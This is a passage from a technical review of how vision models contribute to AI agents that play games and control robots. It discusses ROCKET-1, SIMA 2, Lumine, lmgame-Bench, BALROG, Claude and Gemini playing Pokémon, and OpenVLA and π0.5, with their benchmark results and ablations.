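The second test used realistic images. A simulated robot with a colour camera but no depth sensor had to find a toilet, bed, sofa, television, plant or chair in scanned houses. Chen and colleagues trained the policies on human demonstrations in 80 houses and tested them in 20 others. They replaced InstructBLIP, which reasoned poorly about these scenes, with a newer VLM called Prismatic.

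The question named the target object, as in "Would a toilet be found here?" For one policy, the prompt also included "Why or why not?" so that the vision-language model would explain its answer. In a bedroom, its output might be that toilets are usually in bathrooms and that the image shows a large bed and nightstands. This is useful even when no toilet is in sight, because the robot can leave the room without searching it.

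Over 2,000 searches, the policy succeeded 27.8% of the time without the explanation and 41.9% with it, a 1.5-fold gain. With only the VLM's image encoder, the rate was 11.6%. The best policy using VC-1 reached 15.8%, although it trained for three times as many passes through the data. Part of the gain from the explanation could come from its length, since a longer answer gives the policy more embeddings and the VLM more computation. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of the quality of the reasoning.

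Earlier work with VC-1 reached 60.3% on the same task, using image augmentation and more than ten times as many demonstrations. PR2L learns from less data, but its best result is well below that. It also makes only 3 to 5 decisions per second and needs a person to think of a good question for each task.

### Pointing at the target

In *ROCKET-1* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a VLM points at the object the agent should interact with. This can single out one particular sheep, which a question such as "Is there a sheep in this image?" can't do. OpenAI's GPT-4o breaks the task into steps and chooses the next object and what to do with it, such as mining it or walking up to it. Molmo, a VLM that can answer with image coordinates, marks a point on the object. SAM 2 turns the point into a mask and tracks the object across frames. The policy, ROCKET-1, receives the type of interaction and the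 image, with the mask added as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue.

ROCKET-1 receives the whole scene, whereas SAM-G blanks everything outside its mask. If ROCKET-1's mask leaves out a lava pool, the pool is still visible to the policy.

To train ROCKET-1, Cai and colleagues needed segmentation masks for a huge collection of Minecraft recordings. The recordings include the time when a player hits or uses an object, but not the object's position on the screen. Players usually have the object in the centre of the view just before they act, so Cai and colleagues prompt SAM 2 at that spot and use it to track the object backwards through the recording. The policy therefore trains on masks from the same tracker it later uses during play.

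Cai and colleagues ran 12 tasks in which location matters, such as killing a sheep in the right-hand pen rather than the left-hand one, 32 times each. ROCKET-1 succeeded in 82% of attempts on average when Molmo did the pointing and 95% when an experienced player did. STEVE-1, which follows written instructions, succeeded in 19% when a person wrote them. Some of the gap between the two agents comes from the difficulty of specifying a location in words rather than from better vision. With Molmo, ROCKET-1 also placed an oak door against a diamond block in 91% of attempts, although the training recordings contained no such task.

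The 13-point difference between Molmo and the player is an estimate of how much pointing mistakes lower performance. It may be a little too high, because the player could point at any moment while Molmo pointed only at intervals. In one task, the difference was 41 points.

The complete system also did better on long tasks. Starting with nothing, it obtained a diamond in 25% of 100 runs, compared with 8% for the best earlier system. When it started with a bucket and a diamond pickaxe, it obtained obsidian in half of its runs, which none of the earlier systems had managed. The earlier systems also planned differently, so the masks may not account for all of the improvement.

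### When the mask disappears

Molmo is too slow to run on every frame, so SAM 2 does the tracking in between. Cai and colleagues tested how much the policy depends on SAM 2 by removing it and varying how often Molmo pointed.

| Tracker | Frames between points | Hunt a sheep | Mine an emerald | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 84% | 82% | 0.9 |
| None | 30 | 0% | 3% | 9.2 |
| SAM 2, smallest version | 30 | 84% | 69% | 5.4 |
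| SAM 2, largest version | 30 | 91% | 78% | 2.4 |

Without a tracker, the policy still worked when it received a mask every third frame, but it failed almost completely when it received one only every 30 frames, or 1.5 seconds of play. It failed even though its memory covers up to 128 frames and training randomly hid 75% of the masks so that it would learn to remember the target.

The way the program hid the masks may explain the failure. If it hides each mask independently, a gap of 29 frames or more occurs in only about 0.6% of the 128-frame training clips. The policy would then have trained almost entirely on short gaps. Hiding masks for many consecutive frames might fix that, but a longer memory wouldn't.

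Tracking restored most of the lost performance but reduced speed. All four versions ran more slowly than Minecraft's 20 frames per second, so the game has to pause for them.

SAM 2 can find an object again after the object leaves the view and returns. But ROCKET-1 can't go to a target it has never had in view, so GPT-4o has to lead it there by way of other objects. In *ROCKET-2* (2025), some of the same researchers trained a policy that needs only one or a few masks, which can come from a different view of the scene. In one demonstration, a person marked a hay bale that was out of the agent's sight. In another, the agent used landmarks to pick out the correct tree.

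### Agents that train the vision model too

Most of the leading game agents of 2025 and 2026 no longer use a separate detector and tracker. They are pretrained models, trained further on recorded play, that take the screen as input and output keyboard, mouse or gamepad actions.

| Agent | Pretrained model | Training play | Unseen games in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | Gemini Flash-Lite | Ten games and research environments | ASKA, Minecraft and others |
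| Lumine | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 1,731 hours of Genshin Impact | Wuthering Waves, Honkai: Star Rail, Black Myth: Wukong |
| NitroGen | SigLIP 2 image encoder | 40,000 hours from over 1,000 games | Two games, each left out of one training run |

Google DeepMind trained the agent in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) on recorded play mixed with Gemini's ordinary training data, so that the model would keep its general abilities, and then trained it further with RL. In *Lumine* (ByteDance Seed, 2025), the developers train the vision encoder during the first two stages, at about a third of the language model's learning rate, then freeze it for the last stage, which teaches the model to reason in words before acting.

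For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected online videos in which players display their gamepad inputs on the screen, and trained a separate network to read those inputs. They then covered the displayed gamepad so that the agent could not copy the buttons from the picture and ignore the game. A SigLIP 2 encoder turns a single frame into 256 tokens, and the policy produces the next 16 actions from them without a language model.

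None of these three projects changed only the image encoder, so their results don't show how much the pretrained vision contributed. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) came closer to measuring this in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open VLM, on recorded Minecraft play, and it obtained an iron pickaxe in 11% of runs. They conclude that starting from a pretrained model helps significantly. But Gemma 3 also learned from text, so the benefit may not come from its visual pretraining.

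Recorded play is scarce for most games, so *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) generates it. A coding agent writes small games that exercise a particular skill, such as dodging obstacles or aiming at moving targets. It also writes a scripted player that supplies the demonstrations for training a VLA. The developers evaluated the VLA in Minecraft and, with no further training, in the shooter ViZDoom and a collection called OmniGameArena.

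### Games the agents had not seen

SIMA 2's predecessor, SIMA 1, also had pretrained vision encoders, but it performed poorly in new games. It had learned to find campfires in its training games but struggled to find one in ASKA, a Viking survival game that looks different. In Minecraft, it completed only 2 of 50 kinds of task. SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 at least some of the time, and its overall success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games.

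The SIMA Team suspects that Minecraft's abstract graphics and a lack of knowledge about the game limited SIMA 1. SIMA 2 improved on both and also had a better language model and better training, so the result doesn't show which change mattered most. Minecraft is also widely covered online, so Gemini had probably learned a lot about it before SIMA 2 first played it. ASKA, which came out in June 2024, is a better test of how SIMA 2 plays an unfamiliar game.

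The tasks were hard for people too. Players who were new to the games succeeded on about 19% of first attempts in a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% in ASKA. The SIMA Team considers SIMA 2's performance close to that of a first-time player but warns against comparing the two directly. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, whereas the agent tended to fail because it explored badly.

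Gemini's vision wasn't enough for it to play well without training on actions. In SIMA 2's ten training environments, the original Gemini Flash-Lite model succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts.

Magne and colleagues left a game out of NitroGen's training, then fine-tuned NitroGen on a limited amount of play from that game and compared it with the same network trained from scratch on the same data. Pretraining raised the task success rate by an average of 10% in a game seen from above and 25% in a three-dimensional role-playing game. These gains are relative, so 25% would raise a 40% success rate to 50%. In the role-playing game, with 30 hours of data, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks specific to that game. The comparison measures the value of training on other games, not of SigLIP 2's pretraining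 on ordinary images.

Lumine had trained on only one game, Genshin Impact, and its developers ran it in three others without fine-tuning. In Wuthering Waves, which resembles Genshin Impact, it finished the first two main missions in 107 minutes, while new players averaged 101. In Honkai: Star Rail, which has turn-based combat, it took 7 hours to finish a chapter that takes new players about 4.7. The human averages come from five players with different habits, so the six-minute gap in Wuthering Waves means little. In Black Myth: Wukong, Lumine could walk and fight but couldn't complete longer tasks.

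### How misreadings changed play

Lumine had the most trouble with Black Myth: Wukong, which has the most realistic graphics of the four games. The game hides its health and status displays while the player explores, so Lumine mistook exploration for a cutscene, stopped pressing keys and waited. It also had difficulty recognizing the health bar. Both mistakes concern what the picture means in a game, which Lumine had learned from Genshin Impact. The realistic scenery itself should give little trouble to an encoder pretrained on photographs.

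Wuthering Waves displays an F when the player can interact with something, such as a door or character, but Lumine sometimes read the F as an E because of the game's unusual lettering. Pressing E uses a combat skill, so the interaction didn't happen and the prompt stayed on the screen. This could stall play, even though the mistake would count as only one wrong character on a test of reading text from still images.

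The mistake that wasted the most time happened in a part of Genshin Impact that was missing from the training data. Lumine accidentally switched off the marker that guides the player to the next goal. It tried to switch the marker back on, but moved the mouse while clicking, which the game registered as a drag. Lumine then closed the menu as if the click had worked and wandered around the map for about two hours before trying again. The marker was visibly missing from the screen the whole time. Checking each action against the next image, as UniTeam's home robot did after every grasp, might have saved most of those two hours.

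### Minecraft without the screen

An agent can avoid misreading the screen by getting its information directly from the game. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that four Gemini 4 agents had beaten Minecraft by killing the Ender Dragon, which takes a long chain of mining, crafting and fighting. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reported in *菜就多练？* (2026) that the agents used a tool called Mineflayer to look up each character's position, health, inventory and surroundings, and controlled the characters by writing programs.

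Tom's Hardware reports in *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* that the four agents needed 27 hours and 2,783 programs to beat the game, and that their characters died 605 times on the Easy setting. The agents had close to ground-truth perception, so most of those deaths must have had causes other than poor vision.

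## Chat models that play games from screenshots

PR2L used a vision-language model only to supply embeddings to a policy trained on Minecraft. A general chat model such as Claude, Gemini or GPT can also play by itself. A program sends it a screenshot and a list of possible actions, the model replies with an action in words, and the program presses the matching button. The model usually isn't trained on the game. When it loses, it may have misread the screen, or read it correctly and chosen a bad move. Experiments that change only the input can help separate these causes.

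### Replacing the screenshot with text

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tests 13 chat models on six games. For the four grid-based games (Sokoban, Tetris, 2048 and Candy Crush), a perception module can replace the screenshot with a table of objects and coordinates, such as "Box at (2,3)". The table comes from the game program, so it is ground truth. A separate memory module supplies recent moves and written lessons from earlier mistakes.

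In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot move a box out of a corner. In 2048, the player slides numbered tiles together. The table gives average scores over three runs, with standard deviations, for models without the memory module.

| Model | Sokoban, screenshot | Sokoban, text | 2048, screenshot | 2048, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 ± 0.6 | 5.3 ± 2.1 | 97.6 ± 29.2 | 117.0 ± 6.4 |
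| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 6.0 ± 2.0 | 120.5 ± 3.9 | 117.4 ± 5.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 114.2 ± 7.2 | 115.3 ± 2.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 44.6 ± 11.8 | 73.7 ± 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 57.8 ± 16.4 | 66.3 ± 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 70.4 ± 15.2 | 73.3 ± 5.4 |

In Sokoban, a perfect text description of the board raised o4-mini's score fourfold and Gemini's sixfold, so misreading the screen had been holding both models back. The bottom three models scored zero with or without it, so better vision alone would not have helped them.

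Text made less difference in 2048, perhaps because large printed numbers are easy to read. Even with the text, the bottom three models scored below random play, which earns about 100. The memory module alone raised their scores to between 98 and 107. These models had probably been repeating moves that did nothing. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025), which describes a similar set of modules, cites the need to correct invalid moves in 2048 as a reason to include memory.

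The other two games, Super Mario Bros. and the courtroom game Ace Attorney, don't reduce to a simple grid. For these, OpenAI's o3 model writes the description from the picture, and *lmgame-Bench* reports that the perception module mattered less. In Mario, even using both modules together didn't improve scores by a statistically significant amount. GPT-4o's average distance rose from 1,028 to 2,047, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 1,540 to 1,268, and scores varied by hundreds of points between runs. The descriptions may have helped less partly because o3 can misread the picture. Mario also depends on timing, which a better description doesn't improve.

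### How an accurate description helps

If a model identifies each square of a 6-by-6 Sokoban board correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it will read the whole board correctly in 48% of screenshots (0.98³⁶). In a ten-move game, it would read every board correctly less than once in a thousand games. Many of these errors would be harmless, but one misplaced wall can lead the model to push a box into a corner. Giving the model a table of the board's contents from the game program removes all of these errors.

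The table also leaves the model with less spatial reasoning to do. If it lists a box at (2,3) and a wall at (2,4), the model can tell from the numbers that the box is blocked on that side. With a screenshot, it first has to work out both positions. The person who wrote the perception module has also decided that boxes and walls matter and decoration doesn't, so the model doesn't have to. In some games, the program's memory contains facts that aren't on the screen, such as the layout of an area the player has left.

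A score earned with such a table therefore measures how well a model plans, not how well it reads the screen. Grok 3 mini could not take images as input in *lmgame-Bench*, yet with both modules it scored 5.7 in Sokoban, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.3 under the same conditions. Scores earned with OCAtari's object lists have the same limitation.

### Adding an image to the text

In *BALROG*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) tested a different change by giving models a written description of the game, either alone or with a picture of the current state. The games included BabyAI, in which the player follows instructions such as "go to the blue ball"; Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft; Baba Is AI, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around; and MiniHack, a set of short dungeon tasks.

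The table shows average progress in percent, first with text alone and then with text and an image. The ranges are standard errors.

| Game | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 90B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 77.6 ± 3.7 → 62.0 ± 4.3 | 72.0 ± 6.4 → 66.0 ± 6.7 | 58.4 ± 4.4 → 58.4 ± 4.4 | 68.0 ± 6.6 → 82.0 ± 5.4 |
| Crafter | 33.1 ± 2.3 → 26.8 ± 3.7 | 31.7 ± 1.4 → 14.5 ± 1.8 | 30.2 ± 2.9 → 33.5 ± 2.1 | 32.7 ± 3.2 → 37.3 ± 3.1 |
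| Baba Is AI | 33.7 ± 3.3 → 18.6 ± 2.7 | 43.9 ± 3.5 → 21.9 ± 2.9 | 32.0 ± 3.3 → 31.4 ± 3.2 | 37.5 ± 4.4 → 34.5 ± 4.4 |
| MiniHack | 10.0 ± 4.7 → 5.0 ± 3.4 | 5.0 ± 3.4 → 2.5 ± 2.5 | 5.0 ± 3.5 → 5.0 ± 3.4 | 15.0 ± 5.7 → 22.5 ± 6.6 |
| Average with NetHack | 30.9 → 22.6 | 30.5 → 21.0 | 25.2 → 25.8 | 30.8 → 35.5 |

The last row includes the dungeon game NetHack, where every model made almost no progress. It leaves out TextWorld, which has no pictures but counts towards the study's published text averages. Gemini scored zero in TextWorld because Google's interface kept rejecting the game's harmless text as unsafe. That zero lowers Gemini's published text average and makes it appear to gain almost five points from images, though its results in the other games hardly changed with images.

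GPT-4o, Llama and Claude did about equally well with text alone. Adding an image lowered GPT-4o's and Llama's scores by eight to ten points on average, although they still had the written description. In BabyAI, Crafter and Baba Is AI, the models lost no information, so the image must have interfered with how they used the text. In MiniHack and NetHack, the image replaced a map drawn in keyboard characters, so losing the map could also explain some of the drop.

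Claude's average rose, but its gains on individual games were not clearly larger than chance would produce. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that Claude's training in operating computers helped, since operating a computer also requires acting on what is on a screen.

The researchers also tested whether the models did badly because Crafter's flat tiles look unlike their training images. They made a second version of the game with Minecraft's three-dimensional models and textures, which are common online. The familiar graphics evidently weren't enough to improve play, since all five of the Claude, Gemini and GPT models scored lower with them, most only slightly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell the most, from 37.3% to 25.5%. The Llama results are hard to interpret because the scores for the original graphics differ from those in the main results.

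Many of the worst failures had little to do with images. In NetHack, models often died from eating rotten food. They also left the dungeon by the first staircase, which ends the game at once. When asked, they correctly identified both dangers. OpenAI's o1-preview, which received only text, made the most progress in NetHack, at 1.6%.

### What Claude and Gemini received in Pokémon

In 2025, two public projects let chat models play Pokémon Red and Blue, nearly identical Game Boy games from 1996. The player explores towns and caves, trains creatures and fights battles. The game waits for the next button press, so a model's slow responses only make the playthrough longer.

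David Hershey of Anthropic started Claude Plays Pokémon to learn how Claude handles very long tasks, as he explained in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. Joel Zhang, a developer unaffiliated with Google, built Gemini Plays Pokémon. The table compares the set-ups of these two projects and of a later Claude model, Fable 5.

| | Claude, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Claude Fable 5, 2026 |
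|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Red | Blue | FireRed |
| Picture | Screenshot with coordinate grid | Screenshot with grid | Raw screenshot |
| Values from game memory | Yes, through a memory reader | Player's position, Pokémon team, map details | None |
| Map | Claude's own notes | Text map that fills in as the player explores | None supplied |
| Help with routes | Tool that walks to chosen coordinates | Second copy of Gemini that plans routes | None |
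| Result | Unfinished after a month of streaming | Finished in 813 hours, then in 406.5 | Finished |

*Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the project's own description, explains that before each decision the program takes a screenshot, retrieves data from the game and sends both to Gemini. Zhang kept improving the set-up during the first run and used the final version throughout the second, which was faster. According to BGR, Claude had a memory reader partly to keep it from getting confused when it misread the screen.

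*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* concludes that both models were poor at reading the game's screens, and that Gemini's detailed text labels and text map gave it a significant advantage. Gemini's victory therefore doesn't show that it had better vision than Claude. Claude, however, arguably had the better navigation tool.

During one part of the project, Zhang removed the images from Gemini's input, and Gemini played about as well without them. The test was informal, but it is the closest either project came to changing only the input, and suggests that Gemini was playing mainly from the text. Gemini did well on standard tests with photographs at the time, but it could make little use of the Game Boy's pixels.

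### Misread doors and lost hours

BGR reports that Claude sometimes failed to recognize a door. In the gym where it had to fight a trainer called Brock, it mistook another character, who only gives tips, for Brock. A mistake like this wastes time but doesn't end the game, because the player can try another door or talk to someone else, whereas a single wrong push in Sokoban can make the puzzle unsolvable.

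*Research Notes*, an independent account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, describes a tool that let Claude choose a tile and have the program walk there. Claude used the tool badly because it misidentified tiles on the screen. The experimenter then let the models attach permanent labels to map coordinates, which appeared in both the text and the screenshot. The labels helped immediately, but only a little. Claude had previously got lost while trying to walk through the door of a Pokémon Center and forgotten that it had ever seen the building. With labels, it could at least keep track of where the building was.

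When a chat model makes a mistake in a game, it's often unclear whether it misread the screenshot or chose the wrong action. Claude spent dozens of hours trying to leave Cerulean City, according to GamesRadar+'s *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red*. The way out leads through a house and along a path. Claude eventually got through the house, then jumped down a ledge that put it back in the city. GamesRadar+ attributes the mistake to Claude's reasoning, but Claude might also have failed to recognize the ledge or forgotten where it led. Replaying the same moment with a correct text map could have distinguished between these explanations.

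Gemini spent many hours in Pokémon Blue looking for tea, which doesn't exist in that game. This was one of its longest detours, and vision clearly wasn't the cause. A thirsty guard blocks a road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants tea instead, and Gemini had apparently learned about the remakes in training. For the second run, Zhang told it to play like someone new to the game, which seems to have prevented some mistakes of this kind.

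### Pokémon from screenshots alone

In 2024, Paglieri and colleagues wrote that reliable decision-making from images was "far outside our reach". In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had played Pokémon FireRed from start to finish using only raw screenshots. The model had no maps, navigation aids or values from the game's memory, whereas earlier Claude models had needed a complex set of helpers. To finish such a long game, Fable 5 must have read the screen well enough to find doors, follow paths and choose from menus.

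It is harder to say how much of the progress came from better vision, because the game changed along with the model. FireRed is a remake of Red with colour graphics and a larger screen. Claude models had also become much better at keeping notes. Qingze Hu's blog post *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* gives an example from Anthropic. After 14,000 steps of Pokémon, Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, two of them nearly identical notes about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten well-organized files, including one of lessons from its failures, and had won three gym badges.

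Fable 5 also had prior knowledge of FireRed. When Hu repeated the experiment, it wrote "Oak's Parcel", an item the player has to deliver early on, 141 turns before its first mention in the game. *The Brave Wanderer* attributes half of Fable 5's fluency in FireRed to memorized walkthroughs. Knowing that the next building contains a parcel makes an unclear picture of a shop counter easier to interpret. To reduce this advantage, Hu tested the same model and set-up on a fan-made Pokémon game released in January 2026.

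Choosing an older game with a different map doesn't solve the problem of memorized walkthroughs. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026) reports that the model remembered walkthroughs of Sapphire's region as completely as those of FireRed's. The model also progressed faster in Sapphire than in FireRed.

*lmgame-Bench* shows one way to check for memorization. In Ace Attorney, models whose output resembled fan-made transcripts of the game tended to score higher. When the experimenters hid the characters' names, reworded the text and required explicit reasoning, this correlation disappeared, and the rankings matched separate ratings of the models' reasoning. A Pokémon test would need similar changes to the map and story, but not the graphics, to show how well a model plays from what it sees.

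### Weaknesses that remain in late 2026

Speed still limits which games a chat model can play from screenshots. Hu's Sapphire run took 7 hours and 11 minutes to make 2,000 decisions, or about 13 seconds each, and cost $93.87, nearly five cents per decision. That delay is acceptable in Pokémon, where the game waits for the player's input, but not in Counter-Strike, where enemies keep moving while the model decides. Lumine and NitroGen avoid much of this delay by training on recorded play and producing several actions at a time.

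Playing a long game well also depends on keeping notes. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on the card game Slay the Spire with and without files for storing information between sessions. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often. Much of the recent progress may therefore come from better use of past experience, regardless of how the model receives the current screen.

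Chat models also make bad decisions when they don't have to read a screen, as the Gemini 4 agents did in Minecraft. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) presents PlyBench, which gives chat models simple two-player board games as text. The games have no hidden information or chance, and a computer can calculate the best move exactly in games of modest size, so any bad move is the model's own error. Leading models were still unreliable at these games in August 2026.

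## Robot models that contain their own vision model

A chat model playing Pokémon picks one of a few buttons, but a robot arm needs exact positions and angles several times a second. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are vision-language models trained further on robot recordings, output these positions and angles directly.

A VLA's perception module is harder to test because it is part of the policy. In HomeRobot, Detic passed its labels to another program, so researchers could replace them with correct ones. A VLA has no such labels to replace, so researchers instead freeze part of the network, leave out some of its training data, or change one thing in the scene, then measure the effect on success.

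### One image through OpenVLA

*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a VLA with 7 billion parameters and made its weights and training code public. A later paper on the same model, *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), adds some details of how it processes an image:

1. The model receives one camera image of 224 by 224 pixels and an instruction, such as "put eggplant into pot".
2. DINOv2 and SigLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images as CLIP was, each turn the image into 256 vectors, one per patch. The model joins the two vectors for each patch end to end. DINOv2 contributes more spatial detail, and SigLIP more about what the objects are.
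3. A small network called the projector converts each joined vector into the format that the language model uses for words.
4. The language model, Llama 2, processes the patches and the instruction as a single sequence.
5. It outputs seven tokens, which specify how far the gripper should move and turn in three dimensions and whether it should open or close.

Llama 2 had no tokens for movements, so the developers reassigned the 256 least used tokens in its vocabulary. They divided the usual range of each of the seven numbers that describe a movement in the training data into 256 equal steps, with one token for each step. If the gripper's forward movement ranged over 4 centimetres, each step would be about 0.16 millimetres, fine enough for most tasks. Speed is a bigger limitation, because the model makes about six decisions per second on a high-end consumer graphics card.

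OpenVLA started from Prismatic, the VLM that PR2L used in its house searches. The developers then trained all of its parameters, including both image encoders, on 970,000 recorded robot episodes.

### A separate network for actions

The company Physical Intelligence uses a different design in its models π0 and π0.5. A smaller network, the action expert, sits beside the VLM and draws on its internal features. As Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) explain in *π0.5*, the expert learns by removing noise from recorded movements. Training mixes a recorded chunk of actions a with random noise ω:

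a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω

Here τ is between 0 and 1. The expert receives the mixture and learns to predict ω − a, the difference between the noise and the real movement. On the robot, it turns pure noise into a chunk of actions in ten steps. This is much faster than generating the actions one token at a time. According to Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, π0 can run ten times a second, compared with 1.3 times for a typical VLA that generates tokens.

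π0.5 also writes a short text before it acts:

π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) · π(s | o, ℓ)

The VLM takes the observation o and an instruction ℓ, such as "clean the bedroom", and writes a subtask s, such as "pick up the pillow". The action expert then works from the subtask instead of the original instruction. A person can read the subtask, which helps locate the mistake when the robot goes to the wrong object. If the subtask is "pick up the pillow" but the arm reaches for the blanket, the mistake happened after the VLM chose the subtask.

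### Freezing OpenVLA's encoders

VLM developers often get better results by freezing the image encoder. OpenVLA reports the opposite for robots. It compares two VLMs, each trained on recordings from a small arm called WidowX, once with the encoder frozen and once with it fine-tuned. The average success rate was 46.7% with frozen encoders and 80.0% with fine-tuned ones.

Most of that gap came from one of the two VLMs, which succeeded in 5 of 20 trials with its encoder frozen and 18 of 20 with it fine-tuned. The other succeeded in 23 of 40 trials frozen and 30 of 40 fine-tuned, a difference that could be due to chance. The developers also stopped some tests of frozen encoders early because the robot was moving unstably and almost never succeeding, so the average may understate how much freezing reduced success.

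They later adapted a simpler OpenVLA, with SigLIP as its only encoder, to a different arm. One version used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them, here equal to 1.4% of the model's parameters. Grouping the results by test condition gives these success rates:

| What was trained | Familiar conditions (22 trials) | Unfamiliar conditions (11 trials) | All trials |
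|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 84% | 41% | 70% |
| Everything except the image encoder | 45% | 50% | 47% |
| LoRA additions only | 68% | 68% | 68% |

Freezing reduced performance only in familiar conditions. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulation, where full fine-tuning improved performance on the familiar table but reduced it on the dark one. Eleven trials are too few to establish that pattern here, but they are a reason not to treat the overall 47% as a measure of how much freezing reduces performance in a new scene.

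The second encoder, DINOv2, mattered less to OpenVLA's success than training on data from many robots. A version trained on one robot's data succeeded in 45.6% of 80 trials with DINOv2 and 40.6% without it, and the uncertainty on each figure is more than five points. Training on many robots' data raised success to 76.3%.

### What a VLA inherits

A VLA gets its abilities from two rounds of pretraining, one on internet images and text and one on robot recordings. The OpenVLA paper compares policies that had both rounds, one or neither, after each was trained on the same 10 to 150 demonstrations per task with a new robot arm.

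| Policy | Pretrained VLM | Robot pretraining | Average success on six tabletop tasks, in familiar and unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | no | no | 48.5% |
| Octo | no | yes | 43.4% |
| OpenVLA's network, no robot pretraining | yes | no | 43.4% |
| OpenVLA | yes | yes | 67.2% |

The pretrained VLM also had to be trained on data from other robots before it had any advantage over Diffusion Policy, a much smaller network trained from scratch. OpenVLA did best when a scene contained several objects and the instruction determined which one to move. Diffusion Policy was often better on narrow tasks with a single instruction, such as pouring corn into a pot. The table doesn't isolate the effect of internet pretraining, because Octo has only about 1.3% as many parameters as OpenVLA and the comparison didn't include OpenVLA's network trained on robot data alone.

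Black and colleagues tested how much parts of π0.5's training data mattered by leaving them out. They also tested the robot in three real homes that were absent from its training data, asking it to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. It completed most of these tasks, which typically took two to five minutes. About 400 hours of its training data came from mobile robots doing housework. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as other kinds of robots, captioned images and questions about pictures.

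In mock homes, leaving the internet data out of training made no statistically significant difference to performance on whole household tasks, while leaving out data from other robots clearly lowered it. But when the robot had to pick up a named object from a category missing from its robot data, the version trained without internet data did significantly worse. Captioned photographs can teach a model what an object such as a funnel looks like but not how to lift it, which is consistent with these results.

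The number of homes in the robot data mattered too. When trained on mobile-robot data from 104 locations, π0.5 did about as well in the mock homes as a version that had trained in those homes. A model trained only on data from the mock homes did much worse than either. Working in an unseen home therefore depended more on varied robot data than on what the VLM had learned from the internet.

### What training on actions can erase

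Training a VLA on actions can leave it unable to describe what its camera shows. *ChatVLA* (2025) calls this "spurious forgetting", which suggests that the knowledge is still in the network but that robot training has disturbed the links between images and words needed to reach it. To counter this, ChatVLA mixes written reasoning into the robot training and adds image-and-text examples afterwards. It also gives control and conversation separate expert layers, so that learning one interferes less with the other.

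A robot needs those links to follow instructions. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) points out that every demonstration has many images but only one instruction. A ten-second recording at 30 frames per second gives the policy 300 image-action pairs, all with the same instruction. If the scene usually reveals the task, the policy can predict the actions well from the images alone and learn to ignore the instruction.

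Driess and colleagues identified the action expert as another cause. It starts with random weights, so its early predictions are bad, and the resulting corrections to the VLM's weights can damage useful features. In their example, a robot running π0 picked up a piece of trash when told to put a spoon in a bin.

### Shielding the pretrained model

Freezing the VLM would fully protect it from changes during robot training, but its features were not precise enough for control. Driess and colleagues report that performance with a frozen VLM fell as low as 0%. Their test was stricter than OpenVLA's, which froze only the image encoder and still trained the language model.

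Their alternative, knowledge insulation, lets the VLM keep learning but blocks corrections from the action expert. The expert's attention layers combine the VLM's features with its own:

E_a = P_ab · sg(V_b) + P_aa · V_a

V_b and V_a are features from the VLM and the expert, and P_ab and P_aa determine how much weight each receives. The function sg, for "stop gradient", passes the VLM's features forward unchanged but stops gradients from flowing back into the VLM. It does the same where the expert calculates P_ab.

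The VLM needs another training signal to learn about movement, so it also learns to predict the demonstrated actions as text-like tokens, along with answers to ordinary questions about images. The robot doesn't use these action tokens, because the action expert produces its movements.

On a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance. The insulated model also followed instructions better than π0 and better than a version that let the corrections through and had no image-and-text training. With image-and-text training, the version without insulation also followed instructions well, so blocking the corrections is one of at least two ways to limit the damage.

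The gain was less clear on DROID, a public test of tabletop tasks, where the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. Driess and colleagues work for the company that makes these models, and He and Xu, whose survey includes this study, found no independent replication. The method was nevertheless used in the later model π0.6, according to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), and *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, presents it as an improvement that works across several designs.

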